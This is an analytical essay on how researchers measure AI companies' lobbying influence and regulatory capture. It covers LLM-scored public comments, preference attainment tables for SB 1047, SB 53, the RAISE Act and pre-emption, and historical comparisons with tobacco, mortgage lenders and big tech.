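Research teams increasingly use language models to score comments, because few teams can read 10,000 of them. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka had a model assign each comment to "worldviews" such as "Accelerationist" or "Safety Advocate". In a trial, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash agreed on the institution type about 99% of the time and on the worldview about 85% of the time, and the researchers used Gemini for the full set because it was cheaper. However, both models could be wrong even where they agreed. The prompt also told the model to label any comment that stressed American leadership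 in international competition a "National Security Hawk", so the number of comments with that label partly reflects the instruction.

Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026), in *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, tested whether such scores measure what researchers intend. They used the European Commission's 2020–2021 consultation on AI regulation, in which 348 participants had both submitted a text and answered survey questions about their concerns. A language model, Qwen3.5, scored each text from 0 to 5 for concern about safety, concern about rights and the importance of explainable AI. Its scores were almost identical over five runs, with a reliability above 0.99 (1 is perfect).

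Yet the scores barely matched the same participants' survey answers. The correlation was 0.03 for safety, 0.10 for explainability and 0.18 for rights, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The prompt in effect had the model score whether a text discussed safety risks, while the survey measured how concerned the participant was. Nearly everyone who mentions safety in a consultation expresses concern about it, so the model had little basis for telling mild from strong concern.

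The mismatch also differed between groups, which matters more for measuring influence. Business associations sounded about one standard deviation more worried in their texts than in their survey answers, while public authorities sounded less worried. A researcher who relied on the texts would overestimate how worried business associations were compared with public authorities. The associations may have wanted to appear responsible, but Batzdorfer and Santagiustina caution that their results do not show intent. Their survey is also an imperfect measure of belief, and they tested only one model on one consultation.

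Tran and colleagues could check the extraction of citations against hand-marked documents because a citation is either in the text or not. Scoring concern, support or worldview requires judgement, however, and Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* that a model's score can change with the wording of the prompt or the choice of model. If a team tracking companies' positions over several years switches to a newer model halfway through, it could mistake the effect of the switch for a change in those positions. To avoid this, it could rescore the older comments with the new model and have people code a sample from each year without seeing the model's scores.

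## How can we tell whether companies got the policies they wanted?

Researchers can look for a company's influence by comparing what it asked for in public comments with the final law or rule, but the two may match for other reasons. Officials may have already wanted the same policy, another lobby may have won it, or public opinion may have pushed officials toward it. Researchers have several methods for separating these causes, and each tends to produce different kinds of errors.

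### Five methods and their errors

*Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) compares three methods for measuring influence: preference attainment, process tracing and attributed influence, which means asking people who they think had influence. Researchers also compare the text of proposals with the text of laws, and study how share prices react to political news.

| Method | Evidence | Typical error |
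|---|---|---|
| Preference attainment | Stated positions and the final decision | Credits a company with policies it would have got anyway |
| Process tracing | Documents, records of meetings, interviews | Misses influence that left no trace |
| Attributed influence | Surveys and interviews | Measures reputation instead of influence |
| Text matching | Wording of proposals, drafts and laws | Confuses similar wording with similar meaning |
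| Share-price reactions | Returns around an announcement | Misses decisions that investors expected |

Preference attainment is more informative if it also takes account of the government's starting position:

movement toward the company = |company's ideal − starting position| − |company's ideal − final decision|.

Suppose a bill's strictness runs from 0 to 10. The company wants 2, the government proposes 8, and the law ends up at 6. The law is four points from the company's ideal but two points closer to it than the proposal was. Dür describes two ways in which comparing the law with the proposal can miss some of the company's influence. If safety groups were pushing for 10, the company may have prevented a stricter law as well as winning the two points. And if officials proposed 8 instead of 9 because they expected the company to object, the proposal already reflects some of its influence.

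Process tracing tries to document each step from a company's request to the decision. California's SB 1047, a bill on safety rules for the largest AI models, is an example. In July 2024 Anthropic wrote to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, asking him to drop a planned state agency and to limit lawsuits brought before any harm had occurred. In August Wiener amended the bill on both points and said publicly that he had accepted some of Anthropic's proposals. Because the request, the amendments and Wiener's explanation match, this is good evidence that Anthropic influenced the bill.

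The evidence that companies influenced the bill's fate is weaker. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, as OpenAI, Meta and Google had wanted. But investors, academics and several members of Congress had also opposed it, and Newsom said he vetoed it because it singled out the largest models without regard to how risky their uses were. The public record therefore shows that Anthropic influenced the bill's text, but not who influenced the veto.

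A researcher who insists on seeing every step will miss lobbying behind closed doors. Dür concludes that process tracing probably underestimates influence while preference attainment probably overestimates it, and recommends combining them. Case studies also lack a common standard for judging influence. In one that Dür cites, an oil companies' forum helped block a European pollution-damage fund that it vehemently opposed. The researcher judged the forum not particularly influential because it had influenced only technical questions, but Dür thought a group that achieved its aims should count as highly influential.

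Asking participants who had influence avoids reconstructing events and can cover every channel at once. But people have reasons to distort their answers. A trade association may exaggerate its success to please its members or play it down to avoid provoking opponents. In studies of EU trade policy, nonprofits and business lobbyists each complained that the other side had the influence. Outside experts have no such stake, but they may repeat the common belief that big companies are powerful. For AI, researchers could ask companies, their critics and legislative staff about the same bill and compare the answers. Questions about a single bill work better than questions about influence in general, which people tend to answer based on a few famous cases.

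Text matching can trace a company's wording into a law. A common technique turns each passage into a list of word counts and calculates the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which is 1 if the words appear in identical proportions and 0 if the passages share no words. But passages with opposite meanings can score highly. "Developers must report incidents" and "developers must not report incidents" share four words, so their similarity is 4 ÷ (√4 × √5), or 0.89. Two texts may also resemble each other because both borrowed from a third. New York's RAISE Act, for example, ended up close to California's SB 53, so a match between the New York law and a company's proposal might only show that both drew on SB 53. Tran and colleagues report that computational studies of public comments have found, at best, weak associations between what commenters request and what final rules contain.

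Share prices can indicate whether investors, who have money at stake, think lobbying benefits a company. *How Does Lobbying Regulations Affect the Stock Prices of Firms That Lobby* examined returns around the passage of a US law that tightened lobbying rules. Companies that spent more on lobbying relative to their assets had worse returns than their usual relationship with the market would predict. Investors apparently thought that lobbying was worth something to these companies.

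The method is less useful for a single AI law, because prices move only when investors are surprised. If a veto saves a company $10 billion and investors already think the veto is 90% likely, it should add only $1 billion to the company's value. For a company worth $2 trillion, that is 0.05%, too little to distinguish from ordinary daily price changes. OpenAI and Anthropic also had no public share price when Newsom vetoed SB 1047.

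### Scoring four companies on five decisions

Preference attainment is the easiest of these methods to repeat every year, so we apply it to real decisions below. We took the companies' positions from their own statements.

OpenAI wrote to Wiener in August 2024 opposing SB 1047, and Meta and Google sent him objections that summer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Newsom that the amended bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but said the company was not certain.

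**SB 53**, a narrower California law that Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Anthropic had endorsed it. OpenAI had asked Newsom to let companies comply by following federal or European rules, and it welcomed the final law as a move toward that. Meta called the bill a step toward balanced regulation.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating a weaker version than the legislature had passed. OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support.

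An amendment to the EU's AI Act that took effect in July 2026 delayed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. A year earlier, Meta had said it shared the concerns of European companies that wanted to "stop the clock" on the Act.

OpenAI, Google and Meta asked for **federal pre-emption**, meaning that federal law would override state law, in their comments on the AI Action Plan. Amodei argued publicly against a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1 in July 2025. A bipartisan House draft in June 2026 would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). By 29 November 2026 there was still no statute, only an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency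 statement (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*).

In the table, 1 means the outcome matched the company's position and 0 means it did not. A dash means the statements above don't establish the company's position.

| Decision | Outcome | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Veto, September 2024 | Against: 1 | Leaning for: 0 | Against: 1 | Against: 1 |
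| SB 53 | Law, September 2025 | Welcomed: 1 | For: 1 | Welcomed: 1 | — |
| RAISE Act | Law, December 2025 | Welcomed: 1 | Welcomed: 1 | — | — |
| EU postponement | In force, July 2026 | — | — | Sympathetic: 1 | — |
| Federal pre-emption | No statute by 29 November 2026 | For: 0 | Against: 1 | For: 0 | For: 0 |
| **Score** | | **3 of 4** | **3 of 4** | **3 of 4** | **1 of 2** |

OpenAI and Anthropic have the same score even though they took opposite sides on SB 1047 and on pre-emption. A ranking based on the scores would therefore hide the disagreement that matters most for policy.

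The scores also depend heavily on the coding rules. Each row below changes one rule and leaves the others as they were.

| Coding rule | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the table above | 75% | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| Count only requests and endorsements, not welcomes or sympathy | 50% | 67% | 50% | 50% |
| Treat the executive order as half of pre-emption | 88% | 63% | 88% | 75% |
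| Give pre-emption three times the weight | 50% | 83% | 50% | 25% |
| Include a trade association's position on the EU delay | 75% | 75% | 75% | 67% |

The second row excludes statements that companies made mainly to be polite about a law they could no longer stop. It also gives OpenAI half a point for SB 53, because the law lets companies meet some of its requirements by following federal standards but still imposes duties of its own. This lowers OpenAI's score from 75% to 50%. The last row treats the Computer & Communications Industry Association's view as Google's. The association's members include Google and Meta, and its European office called for a pause in June 2025.

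There is a good argument for each rule. The December 2025 executive order gave supporters of pre-emption part of what they wanted by telling the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws, but it did not repeal any of those laws. Pre-emption probably deserves extra weight because it could affect every state AI law at once. Dür points out that a group that wins on only 20% of issues may still be very influential if those are the issues it cares about most. Researchers should choose the weights before they see the outcomes, since otherwise they can produce almost any ranking.

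Pre-emption will be hard to code even if Congress passes a law. The June draft's sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, later introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from adding obligations for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November 2026 Trahan proposed what Broadband Breakfast calls "floor preemption", in which state laws that protect people more than the federal law would survive. Under a simple yes-or-no code, floor preemption would count as a win for OpenAI, Google and Meta, although it would leave in place the strict state laws that pre-emption was supposed to remove. It would also count as a loss for Anthropic, even though Anthropic wanted a federal transparency standard and might be pleased with the result.

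Even if every position and outcome were coded correctly, we still wouldn't know what would have happened without the companies' influence. Newsom might have vetoed SB 1047 even if every AI company had stayed silent. The companies may also have welcomed SB 53 only because they feared another bill like SB 1047, in which case their success partly reflects lower expectations. The table scores at most four decisions per company, so it is useful as a record of positions and outcomes but not for ranking influence.

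### Does money predict success?

Larger studies can compare winners and losers across many issues. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) followed 98 US policy issues for four years. The researchers asked randomly chosen lobbyists what they had worked on most recently, then identified everyone lobbying on each of those issues. They found that about 60% of the campaigns failed to change policy, and that resources explained less than 5% of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts. Dür notes that business groups were only slightly more successful than others.

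One reason is that lobbies on opposite sides of an issue partly cancel each other out. Another is that rich and poor groups often work on the same side, so they win or lose together whatever their budgets. The existing policy also has a strong advantage, because a proposal has to get through committees, both houses of Congress and the president, and opponents can stop it at any of these stages.

Wealth could still be politically useful despite these findings. Existing policy already reflects earlier lobbying, so a company that spends money to keep a favourable rule may appear to have changed nothing. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) offers another way to reconcile the results with evidence that elites get what they want, arguing that the positions of a small, established top tier of groups affect policy even though total spending does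 not. But these groups may also win often because they defend the status quo or already agree with officials.

Kang (2015), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, reaches a similar conclusion about policy but a very different one about profit. Kang studied energy lobbying in the US Congress of 2007–2008, splitting bills into their separate policies and using text matching to follow each policy from one bill to another. This method captures provisions that Congress moves from failed bills into successful ones, which happens often. A solar tax credit, for example, was in an energy bill that failed, but it later became law as part of the bank bailout. Only 5 of the 445 bills became law (1.1%), but 45 of the 538 policies did (8.4%). A researcher who tracked AI bills instead of their provisions could therefore record a lobbying success as a failure.

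Lobbying reports do not show how much was spent on each policy, so Kang estimated the amounts with a mathematical model. In the model, four coalitions (coal, oil and gas, nuclear, and renewables) decide how much to spend on each policy, taking into account what the others will do. Lobbying changed a policy's chance of becoming law by an average of only 0.05 percentage points, but the average return on lobbying spending was 137–152%, depending on the coalition.

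A worked example shows how both can be true. Kang estimated that a policy was worth $802 million to the coal coalition on average, and that the coalition spent about $292,000 on each policy it lobbied on. If that spending raised the chance of a good outcome by 0.09 percentage points, the expected gain would be

$802 million × 0.0009 = about $722,000.

The coalition's net gain would be about $430,000, a return of roughly 147%, close to the 146% that Kang estimated for coal.

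Baumgartner and colleagues could not have detected an effect this small. By a standard rule of thumb, a study would need about five million policies in each of two groups to reliably distinguish an 8.40% chance of success from an 8.45% chance. So money can be a poor predictor of who wins and still be a good investment. This helps explain why companies lobby on bills that almost certainly won't pass. If pre-emption were worth $2 billion to an AI company, raising its chances by a tenth of a percentage point would be worth $2 million, more than OpenAI's reported lobbying spending in the second quarter of 2026.

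Kang's estimates of the returns to lobbying are less certain than the finding that lobbying has a small effect on policy. Nobody observes what a policy is worth to an industry, so the model estimates it from how much the coalitions spend on lobbying. In one encouraging check, the model puts the average value of a policy aimed at renewables at $770 million, close to the $736 million average for policies in the data that authorised a specific amount of spending, most of them for renewables. But the model also predicts that 5.4% of the policies nobody lobbied on would become law, when none did. Kang warns against applying the results to other subjects, and against concluding that a ban on lobbying would change little. The study only covers policies after they are introduced in Congress, so it misses any influence over what legislators propose.

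There is some evidence that blocking a policy is easier than passing one. In Kang's model, a coalition that spends $3 million unopposed can lower a policy's chances by up to 1.2 percentage points but raise them by only 0.05. However, this gap depends on the model's assumptions and disappears in another version. Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy* describes a separate study of a 2009 US climate bill, which found that lobbying by companies that expected to lose money from the bill was significantly more effective. If the same holds for AI, a company that opposes state safety bills has an easier task than one that wants Congress to override them.

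### When spending follows a threat

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The decision came during the company's biggest lobbying quarter up to that point. Anthropic was able to restore them on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*.

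Companies hire lobbyists when they have a lot to lose, so high spending can be a sign of exposure rather than influence. This is the more natural explanation for Anthropic's high spending this quarter. The company was already in a dispute with the Pentagon, and during the quarter it suffered one of the most severe actions the US government had taken against an AI developer.

The order cannot explain the whole increase. By 12 June, 72 of the quarter's 91 days had passed. The filing gives only one total for the quarter, so it does not show whether Anthropic spent most of the money before the order or spent heavily in the last 19 days. Monthly reports and the dates of Anthropic's contacts with the Commerce Department would help to settle this.

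This problem can make effective lobbying look counterproductive. Suppose a company spends $1 million on lobbying in a quiet quarter and $2 million when government threatens to act against it. The extra lobbying stops half of the threats, all of which would otherwise have been carried out. Government would then act against the company only in quarters when it spent $2 million, so a simple comparison would suggest that lobbying provokes government action. To avoid this error, researchers need to record threats as well as actions, including proposals that officials later dropped.

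The withdrawal also shows how much preference attainment scores depend on the date chosen. A dataset that recorded outcomes on 30 June, the last day of the quarter, would give Anthropic a 0, while one that recorded them a day later would give it a 1. Researchers couldn't tell from either score why the government let the models return. Anthropic's lobbyists may have persuaded officials, the company may have satisfied their concerns, or customers may have complained. Researchers using process tracing would look for any conditions attached to the models' return and compare them with what the Commerce Department had asked for in June. If Anthropic accepted everything the department wanted, the return would be a sign of the government's power over the company.

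### Structural power as a rival explanation

Structural power can also explain why a company got the policy it wanted. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that governments depend on businesses to invest and create jobs, so officials look after business interests to avoid an economic slowdown, even if no company asks them to.

Preference attainment counts structural power as success, because the outcome matches what the company wants. Dür considers this an advantage, since the method can detect power even when nothing visible happens, but in a study of lobbying it is a source of error. Process tracing can miss structural power, because when officials anticipate a company's reaction, there is no request or meeting to find.

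Newsom's veto of SB 1047 may be an example of a state's economic dependence on AI companies influencing policy. In his veto message, Newsom noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. OpenAI had warned in a letter that the bill could lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. Making that argument to a legislator is lobbying, but the argument carries weight because the state already depends on the industry, and Newsom might have had the same worry without the letter.

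Researchers can measure several kinds of dependence directly:

- **Investment:** AI companies' share of a state's or country's business investment, jobs and tax revenue, and how easily they could move elsewhere.
- **Government contracts:** the share of an agency's AI work that depends on one supplier, and how long it would take to switch.
- **Expertise:** the share of government model tests that need a company's cooperation, and the number of officials who could do the tests without it.

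The leverage a company gets from a government contract depends as much on how many other suppliers could do the work as on the contract's value. A $5 million contract that nobody else can fulfil may give a company more leverage than a $200 million contract that three competitors could take over next month. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, argue that the most capable models will tend to have few suppliers, because high training costs and low running costs favour a few large producers. They list regulatory capture among the possible consequences. They also note that competition is likely to be intense for models behind the frontier, so a government that can use a slightly weaker model is less dependent on any one company.

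If structural power is the main reason AI companies get favourable policies, governments that depend more on them should treat them more favourably, even on issues where the companies are silent. If lobbying is the main reason, policies should follow the companies' requests, and governments should ignore the interests of companies that don't ask. The EU's postponement partly fits the structural explanation, because the Commission was worried about European competitiveness and many of the companies that benefited were not frontier developers. But European businesses and trade associations had also lobbied hard for a delay, so the case does not show which cause mattered more.

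California is harder to explain with the structural account. Few governments have more to lose if AI companies leave, yet California passed SB 53 when most states had no comparable law. The state's dependence may still have made SB 53 milder than SB 1047. The events of June 2026 also show that the effect of dependence has limits, since the US government was willing to lose access to two of the most advanced models for 19 days.

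### What it takes to prove capture

Carpenter and Moss turn their definition of regulatory capture into three tests. Anyone who claims that capture has occurred must:

- give an account of the public interest that other people could challenge and show to be wrong
- show that policy moved away from the public interest and toward the industry's interest
- show that the industry acted with the intention of causing this shift, and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

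The first test rules out circular arguments. If "the public interest" means whatever the industry opposes, every industry success is capture by definition. The third test requires effect as well as intention, so it excludes cases where a company lobbied hard for a change that would have happened anyway.

Colorado's AI law shows how hard the tests are to meet. The state passed a broad AI Act in 2024, and xAI and the US Justice Department later challenged it in court. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, objected that the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast.

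Capture is plausible in this case but unproven. The first test requires a standard of the public interest that is separate from the legislature's own view, such as the number of people whom biased AI systems harm under each version of the law. The 2024 Act can't serve as that standard, because the same legislature later decided that the public was better off with the weaker replacement. The second test is easier to meet, at least in part, because the replacement dropped duties that developers would have had to pay for. On the third, xAI's lawsuit is clear evidence of action and intent. It is much less clear that the lawsuit caused the change, because the Justice Department was also suing, other businesses had complained about the cost, and Polis had expressed reservations about the original Act when signing it.

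Most claims of capture would probably do no better. In *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) observe that generations of research have shown mainly that regulators' decisions are partly correlated with industry interests. Even a frank private document may not be enough. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the new railroad regulator, because it would come to take the "railroad view of things". Carpenter and Moss point out that this letter, which scholars have often quoted as proof of capture, shows only what one interested observer expected. An AI executive's leaked email predicting that a regulator would be friendly would have the same weakness. To meet the third test, researchers would need evidence of what officials planned to do before the company approached them, such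 as an earlier draft of the rule, and of why they changed their plans.

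## How did influence build up in tobacco, finance and earlier technology companies?

Tobacco companies, banks and older technology companies have long political histories, so researchers can check which signs of influence were public at the time and which came out only later. The delay was longest for tobacco, where some of the most convincing documents stayed secret for about 30 years.

| Industry | Visible at the time | Came to light later | Best link between company and policy |
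|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | Campaign contributions, advertising, testimony | Internal memos, hidden payments to scientists | Company plans that match later laws |
| Finance | Lobbying reports, comment letters, meeting logs | How lobbying lenders' loans performed, supervisors' career paths | A bill that largely followed a bank's draft |
| Earlier technology companies | Lobbying reports, hiring, White House visits | A regulator's internal memos | None as clear as in the other two |

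### Tobacco's secret evidence

In the 1980s anyone could look up the tobacco industry's contributions to members of Congress, read its advertisements and hear its trade association, the Tobacco Institute, argue against smoking rules. Lobbying reports were of little use because the disclosure law at the time had large gaps, and the current law did not take effect until 1996.

Scientists had already established that secondhand smoke was harmful. According to the National Cancer Institute (1999), the US Surgeon General concluded in 1986 that it causes lung cancer in adults and respiratory problems in children. Separating smokers from non-smokers within the same airspace reduced exposure but did not eliminate it. The National Academy of Sciences reached similar conclusions around the same time, and the Environmental Protection Agency published its own assessment in 1992.

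Public debate about passive smoking lagged behind the science. Kennedy and Bero (1999) examined newspaper and magazine coverage of the research and found that much of it still presented the research as controversial. They recorded whom journalists quoted and which studies they cited, since either choice could make the research seem controversial. Researchers could have built this indicator during the debate, using only a library.

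In *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (1998), Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero checked whether 106 reviews published between 1980 and 1995 were written by people with ties to the tobacco industry.

| Authors | Reviews | Found passive smoking not harmful | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With industry ties | 31 | 29 | 94% |
| Without known ties | 75 | 10 | 13% |
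| All | 106 | 39 | 37% |

Review authors with tobacco industry ties were about seven times as likely as other authors to find no harm (94% against 13%), and the quality of the reviews did not explain the gap. BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* reported that they were "88 times more likely" to do so, but that figure is an odds ratio. The odds of finding no harm were 29 to 2 for authors with ties and 10 to 65 for the others, which gives a ratio of 94, or 88 after adjusting for the quality, topic and date of the reviews.

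The effect on a regulator reading the literature was similar whether the money changed the authors' minds or went to people who already doubted the harm. More than a third of all the reviews found no harm, compared with only about an eighth of those by authors without known ties. Readers could not easily account for those ties, because three quarters of the articles did not disclose their funding.

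Evidence of the tobacco companies' intent came from their own files. In 1994 Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, received about 4,000 pages of documents that a paralegal had copied from the files of the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson. In a 1963 memo, the company's general counsel called nicotine addictive, 31 years before the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress they did not believe it was. Lawsuits by US states then forced the companies to release millions more documents, and a 1998 settlement with 46 states required them to put the files online.

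The files also contained political plans, which researchers could compare with the laws that followed. In a 1994 presentation, a Philip Morris executive described statewide laws that override local smoking rules as a way to move the fight from towns to state legislatures, where the company was stronger. By the end of 1998, about 30 states had such laws. A plan that matches the outcome is much better evidence of influence than a contribution record, because the plan shows what the company wanted, why, and how it meant to get it. The match still doesn't prove that every one of those states would have acted differently without the industry.

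A second case took longer to emerge. In *Working the System* (2010), Katherine Smith, Gary Fooks and colleagues used more than 700 internal documents to trace British American Tobacco's campaign in the 1990s to get the European Union to weigh the costs to business before passing new rules. The company recruited other large companies and worked through a Brussels think tank, which made its own role hard to see. The EU's 1997 Treaty of Amsterdam included language on keeping burdens to a minimum. Some governments also wanted lighter regulation, so the company was not solely responsible for this outcome. Anyone who looked only at tobacco bills would have missed the campaign. The study appeared 13 years after governments signed the treaty.

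Public data could support a weaker version of the same argument. *Are Tobacco Industry Campaign Contributions Influencing State Legislative Behavior?* (1998), by Fred Monardi and Glantz, compared contributions with legislators' records on tobacco control in six states. Legislators who received more tobacco money were friendlier to the industry, even after controlling for party. The statistical model allowed for money and behaviour to influence each other, but it depends on assumptions about which factors affect only the money or only the behaviour. A sceptic can reject those assumptions, but evidence from a memo describing the company's plan does not depend on them.

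The industry still had influence after the documents were released. In 1998 the Senate considered a bill to raise cigarette prices and give the Food and Drug Administration power over tobacco. The industry reported more than $70 million in federal lobbying that year, according to the nonprofit OpenSecrets, and spent about $40 million on a national advertising campaign. The bill failed in June, and Congress did not give the agency this power until 2009.

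### Mortgage lenders before the 2008 crisis

The finance industry left a much better public record than tobacco, but few people put the information together in time. *Seven Questions about Political Influence and the Financial Crisis* cites a Wall Street Journal report that two mortgage lenders, Ameriquest and Countrywide, spent millions of dollars on political donations, campaign contributions and lobbying between 2002 and 2006 to defeat laws against predatory lending. The companies had to disclose much of this spending at the time, but the newspaper published its report on 31 December 2007, after the market for risky mortgages had collapsed.

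*A Fistful of Dollars* (Igan, Mishra and Tressel, 2011) combined lobbying reports with data on mortgage lending to test whether lenders that lobbied differed from the rest. Between 2000 and 2007, lenders that lobbied more on mortgage issues made larger loans relative to borrowers' incomes. Their lending grew faster, and so did the share of their loans that they packaged and sold to investors. In 2008, more borrowers fell behind on their payments in areas where these lenders had expanded fastest.

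The lobbying lenders' shares did unusually badly when the investment banks Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers failed, and unusually well when the government announced its bailout. These lenders were also more likely than other lenders to receive bailout money. Investors may have expected political connections to help, or they may have known that these lenders were in the worst trouble and had the most to gain from a rescue.

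The study gives strong evidence that lobbying and risk were correlated. It gives weaker evidence of what the lobbying achieved, because a lender with a risky business has more reason to lobby against restrictions, whether or not the lobbying succeeds. To determine what lobbying achieved, researchers need to identify a specific rule and find evidence of its effects.

The 2004 decision by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency to free national banks from state lending laws, which Kwak examined, comes close. The agency adopted the rule largely unchanged despite strong opposition in the comments. In *Credit-Induced Boom and Bust* (2017), Marco Di Maggio and Amir Kermani compared places where the decision removed state limits on many lenders with places where it changed less. They estimated that it increased annual lending by 11% in 2004–2006, and that house prices and employment later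 fell more sharply where lending had grown. National banks had wanted the rule, but the agency might have adopted it with little lobbying, because it had its own reason to favour them: its budget comes from fees paid by the banks it supervises.

Data on regulators' careers also came too late to serve as a warning. In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014), David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi used CVs posted online to follow bank supervisors between government and private jobs. More supervisors left for the private sector when banking was booming and when enforcement was intense. If they were trading leniency for jobs, we would expect more to leave when enforcement was lax.

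Lucca and colleagues think a better explanation is that strict and complicated regulation makes a supervisor's knowledge more valuable to banks. This contrasts with the favouritism among patent examiners, and it means a wave of departures from an AI regulator could follow tough enforcement as easily as weak enforcement. However, the CVs show only when people moved and not how they treated the bank that later hired them, so lenient supervision of one bank could still be hidden by the average.

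### Lobbying over the Dodd-Frank rules

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 was at least partly a political defeat for the banks, since it imposed hundreds of new requirements. Agencies still had to write the detailed rules, so much of the fight moved there. One of these rules, the Volcker rule, stops banks from making certain speculative trades with their own money. In *Don't "Screw Joe the Plummer"* (2013), the legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec studied how agencies prepared it. Members of the public sent most of the comments, largely as form letters, while financial firms, their trade associations and their lawyers had most of the meetings with the agencies.

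Agencies published logs of these meetings as they happened, so this was one of the best-documented lobbying campaigns of its time. But the logs contain little about what the banks gained, so reporters had to find drafts to learn that.

In May 2013 The New York Times obtained emails showing that Citigroup's recommendations appeared in more than 70 of the 85 lines of a House bill. The bill would have weakened a part of Dodd-Frank that pushed some derivatives trading out of banks with government-insured deposits. It passed the House but not the Senate. In December 2014 Congress put a similar change into a large spending bill, which became law. A researcher who followed only the original bill would have recorded the lobbying as a failure. Kang's method avoids this error by tracking individual provisions.

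This is about the closest link in the public record between a bank's wording and a law. But Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, had also objected to the original provision, so Congress might have changed it without Citigroup's draft. The bank's influence is therefore clearer in how Congress changed the provision than in its decision to change it.

### Were the regulators captured or mistaken?

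Some economists think regulators failed before 2008 mainly because they shared the banks' mistaken beliefs. Many regulators and bankers thought that house prices were unlikely to fall nationwide, that selling mortgages to investors spread the risk, and that banks would protect themselves from losses. Alan Greenspan, who led the Federal Reserve until 2006, told Congress in October 2008 that he was in "shocked disbelief" that lenders had not protected themselves. If he was sincere, banks did not need to pressure him to leave them alone.

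In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (2014), Ing-Haw Cheng, Sahil Raina and Wei Xiong used the personal home purchases of managers who worked on packaging and selling mortgages to test whether they saw the crash coming. Managers who did should have sold their houses or put off buying. On average they did neither, and some groups increased their exposure to the housing market. People who lost their own money this way probably believed what they were telling regulators.

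This result weakens the claim that bankers knew the truth and hid it, as tobacco executives had. But bankers may still have influenced regulators, who might have held the industry's view because they spent so much time with bankers. Kwak calls this cultural capture. In that case, bankers would have influenced regulators by passing on a mistaken belief that they held themselves.

The beliefs were also less widely shared than Greenspan's surprise suggests. Several states had passed laws against abusive loans, and Edward Gramlich, a Federal Reserve governor, had warned about subprime lending. A shared mistake is a good explanation for why so few officials prepared for a national collapse in house prices, but a poorer one for the decision to override the states that had seen a problem with the loans. Lobbying and the agency's financial interest in keeping its banks happy remain plausible causes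 of that decision.

### Google, Facebook and Amazon in Washington

Microsoft gave later technology companies an early example of the danger of ignoring Washington. It opened an office there only in 1995, and three years later the Justice Department sued it for abusing a monopoly. Amazon had a policy chief in Washington by about 2000, Google opened its office in 2005 and Facebook followed in 2007. At first they spent little on lobbying. OpenSecrets lists $260,000 for Google in 2005 and about $208,000 for Facebook in 2009.

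The companies' own reports for later years show how much this changed. None of these figures is adjusted for inflation.

| Federal lobbying, $ million | 2012 | 2018 | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 16.5 | 21.2 | 7.5 | 13.1 |
| Facebook (Meta) | 4.0 | 12.6 | 19.7 | 26.3 |
| Amazon | 2.5 | 14.2 | 18.7 | 17.9 |

Some early political outcomes favored technology companies. In January 2012 Congress dropped two bills against online piracy after Google and other websites protested on their own pages and millions of users objected. Most of that pressure would not appear in a lobbying report. In January 2013 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) closed its investigation of Google's search business without suing.

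Two years later the FTC accidentally gave The Wall Street Journal part of an internal report on the case. In it, some staff recommended suing Google over several practices, though not over the main complaint that it favoured its own services in search results. The newspaper also counted about 230 White House meetings with Google employees since President Obama took office. The FTC replied that its decision on search had followed the advice of its legal and economic bureaus.

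In 2021, Politico published more of the file, including over 300 pages of memos. They showed that FTC economists had expected people to keep searching mainly on computers and had seen limited potential for growth in advertising that tracks users across the web. Both forecasts were badly wrong. The memos therefore fit an explanation of mistaken judgement at least as well as one of capture. Nobody has found a document showing that Google's access to the White House changed an FTC vote.

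As the companies spent more, several of their political outcomes got worse:

- In 2018 Congress narrowed websites' legal protection for content that promotes sex trafficking, and the EU began to enforce a strict privacy law.
- The Justice Department sued Google in October 2020, and the FTC sued Facebook two months later and Amazon in 2023.
- In 2022 the EU adopted the Digital Markets Act, which imposes special duties on the largest platforms.
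- In August 2024 a US court ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search.

Large technology companies had some success with lobbying. They did best at stopping bills in Congress, and worse in Europe and in some courts. In 2022, two US bills to limit the power of large platforms won support from both parties in a Senate committee but never got a vote in the full Senate. In November 2025, a judge rejected the FTC's case against Meta. One would expect lobbying to matter less in court, because judges do not meet with lobbyists.

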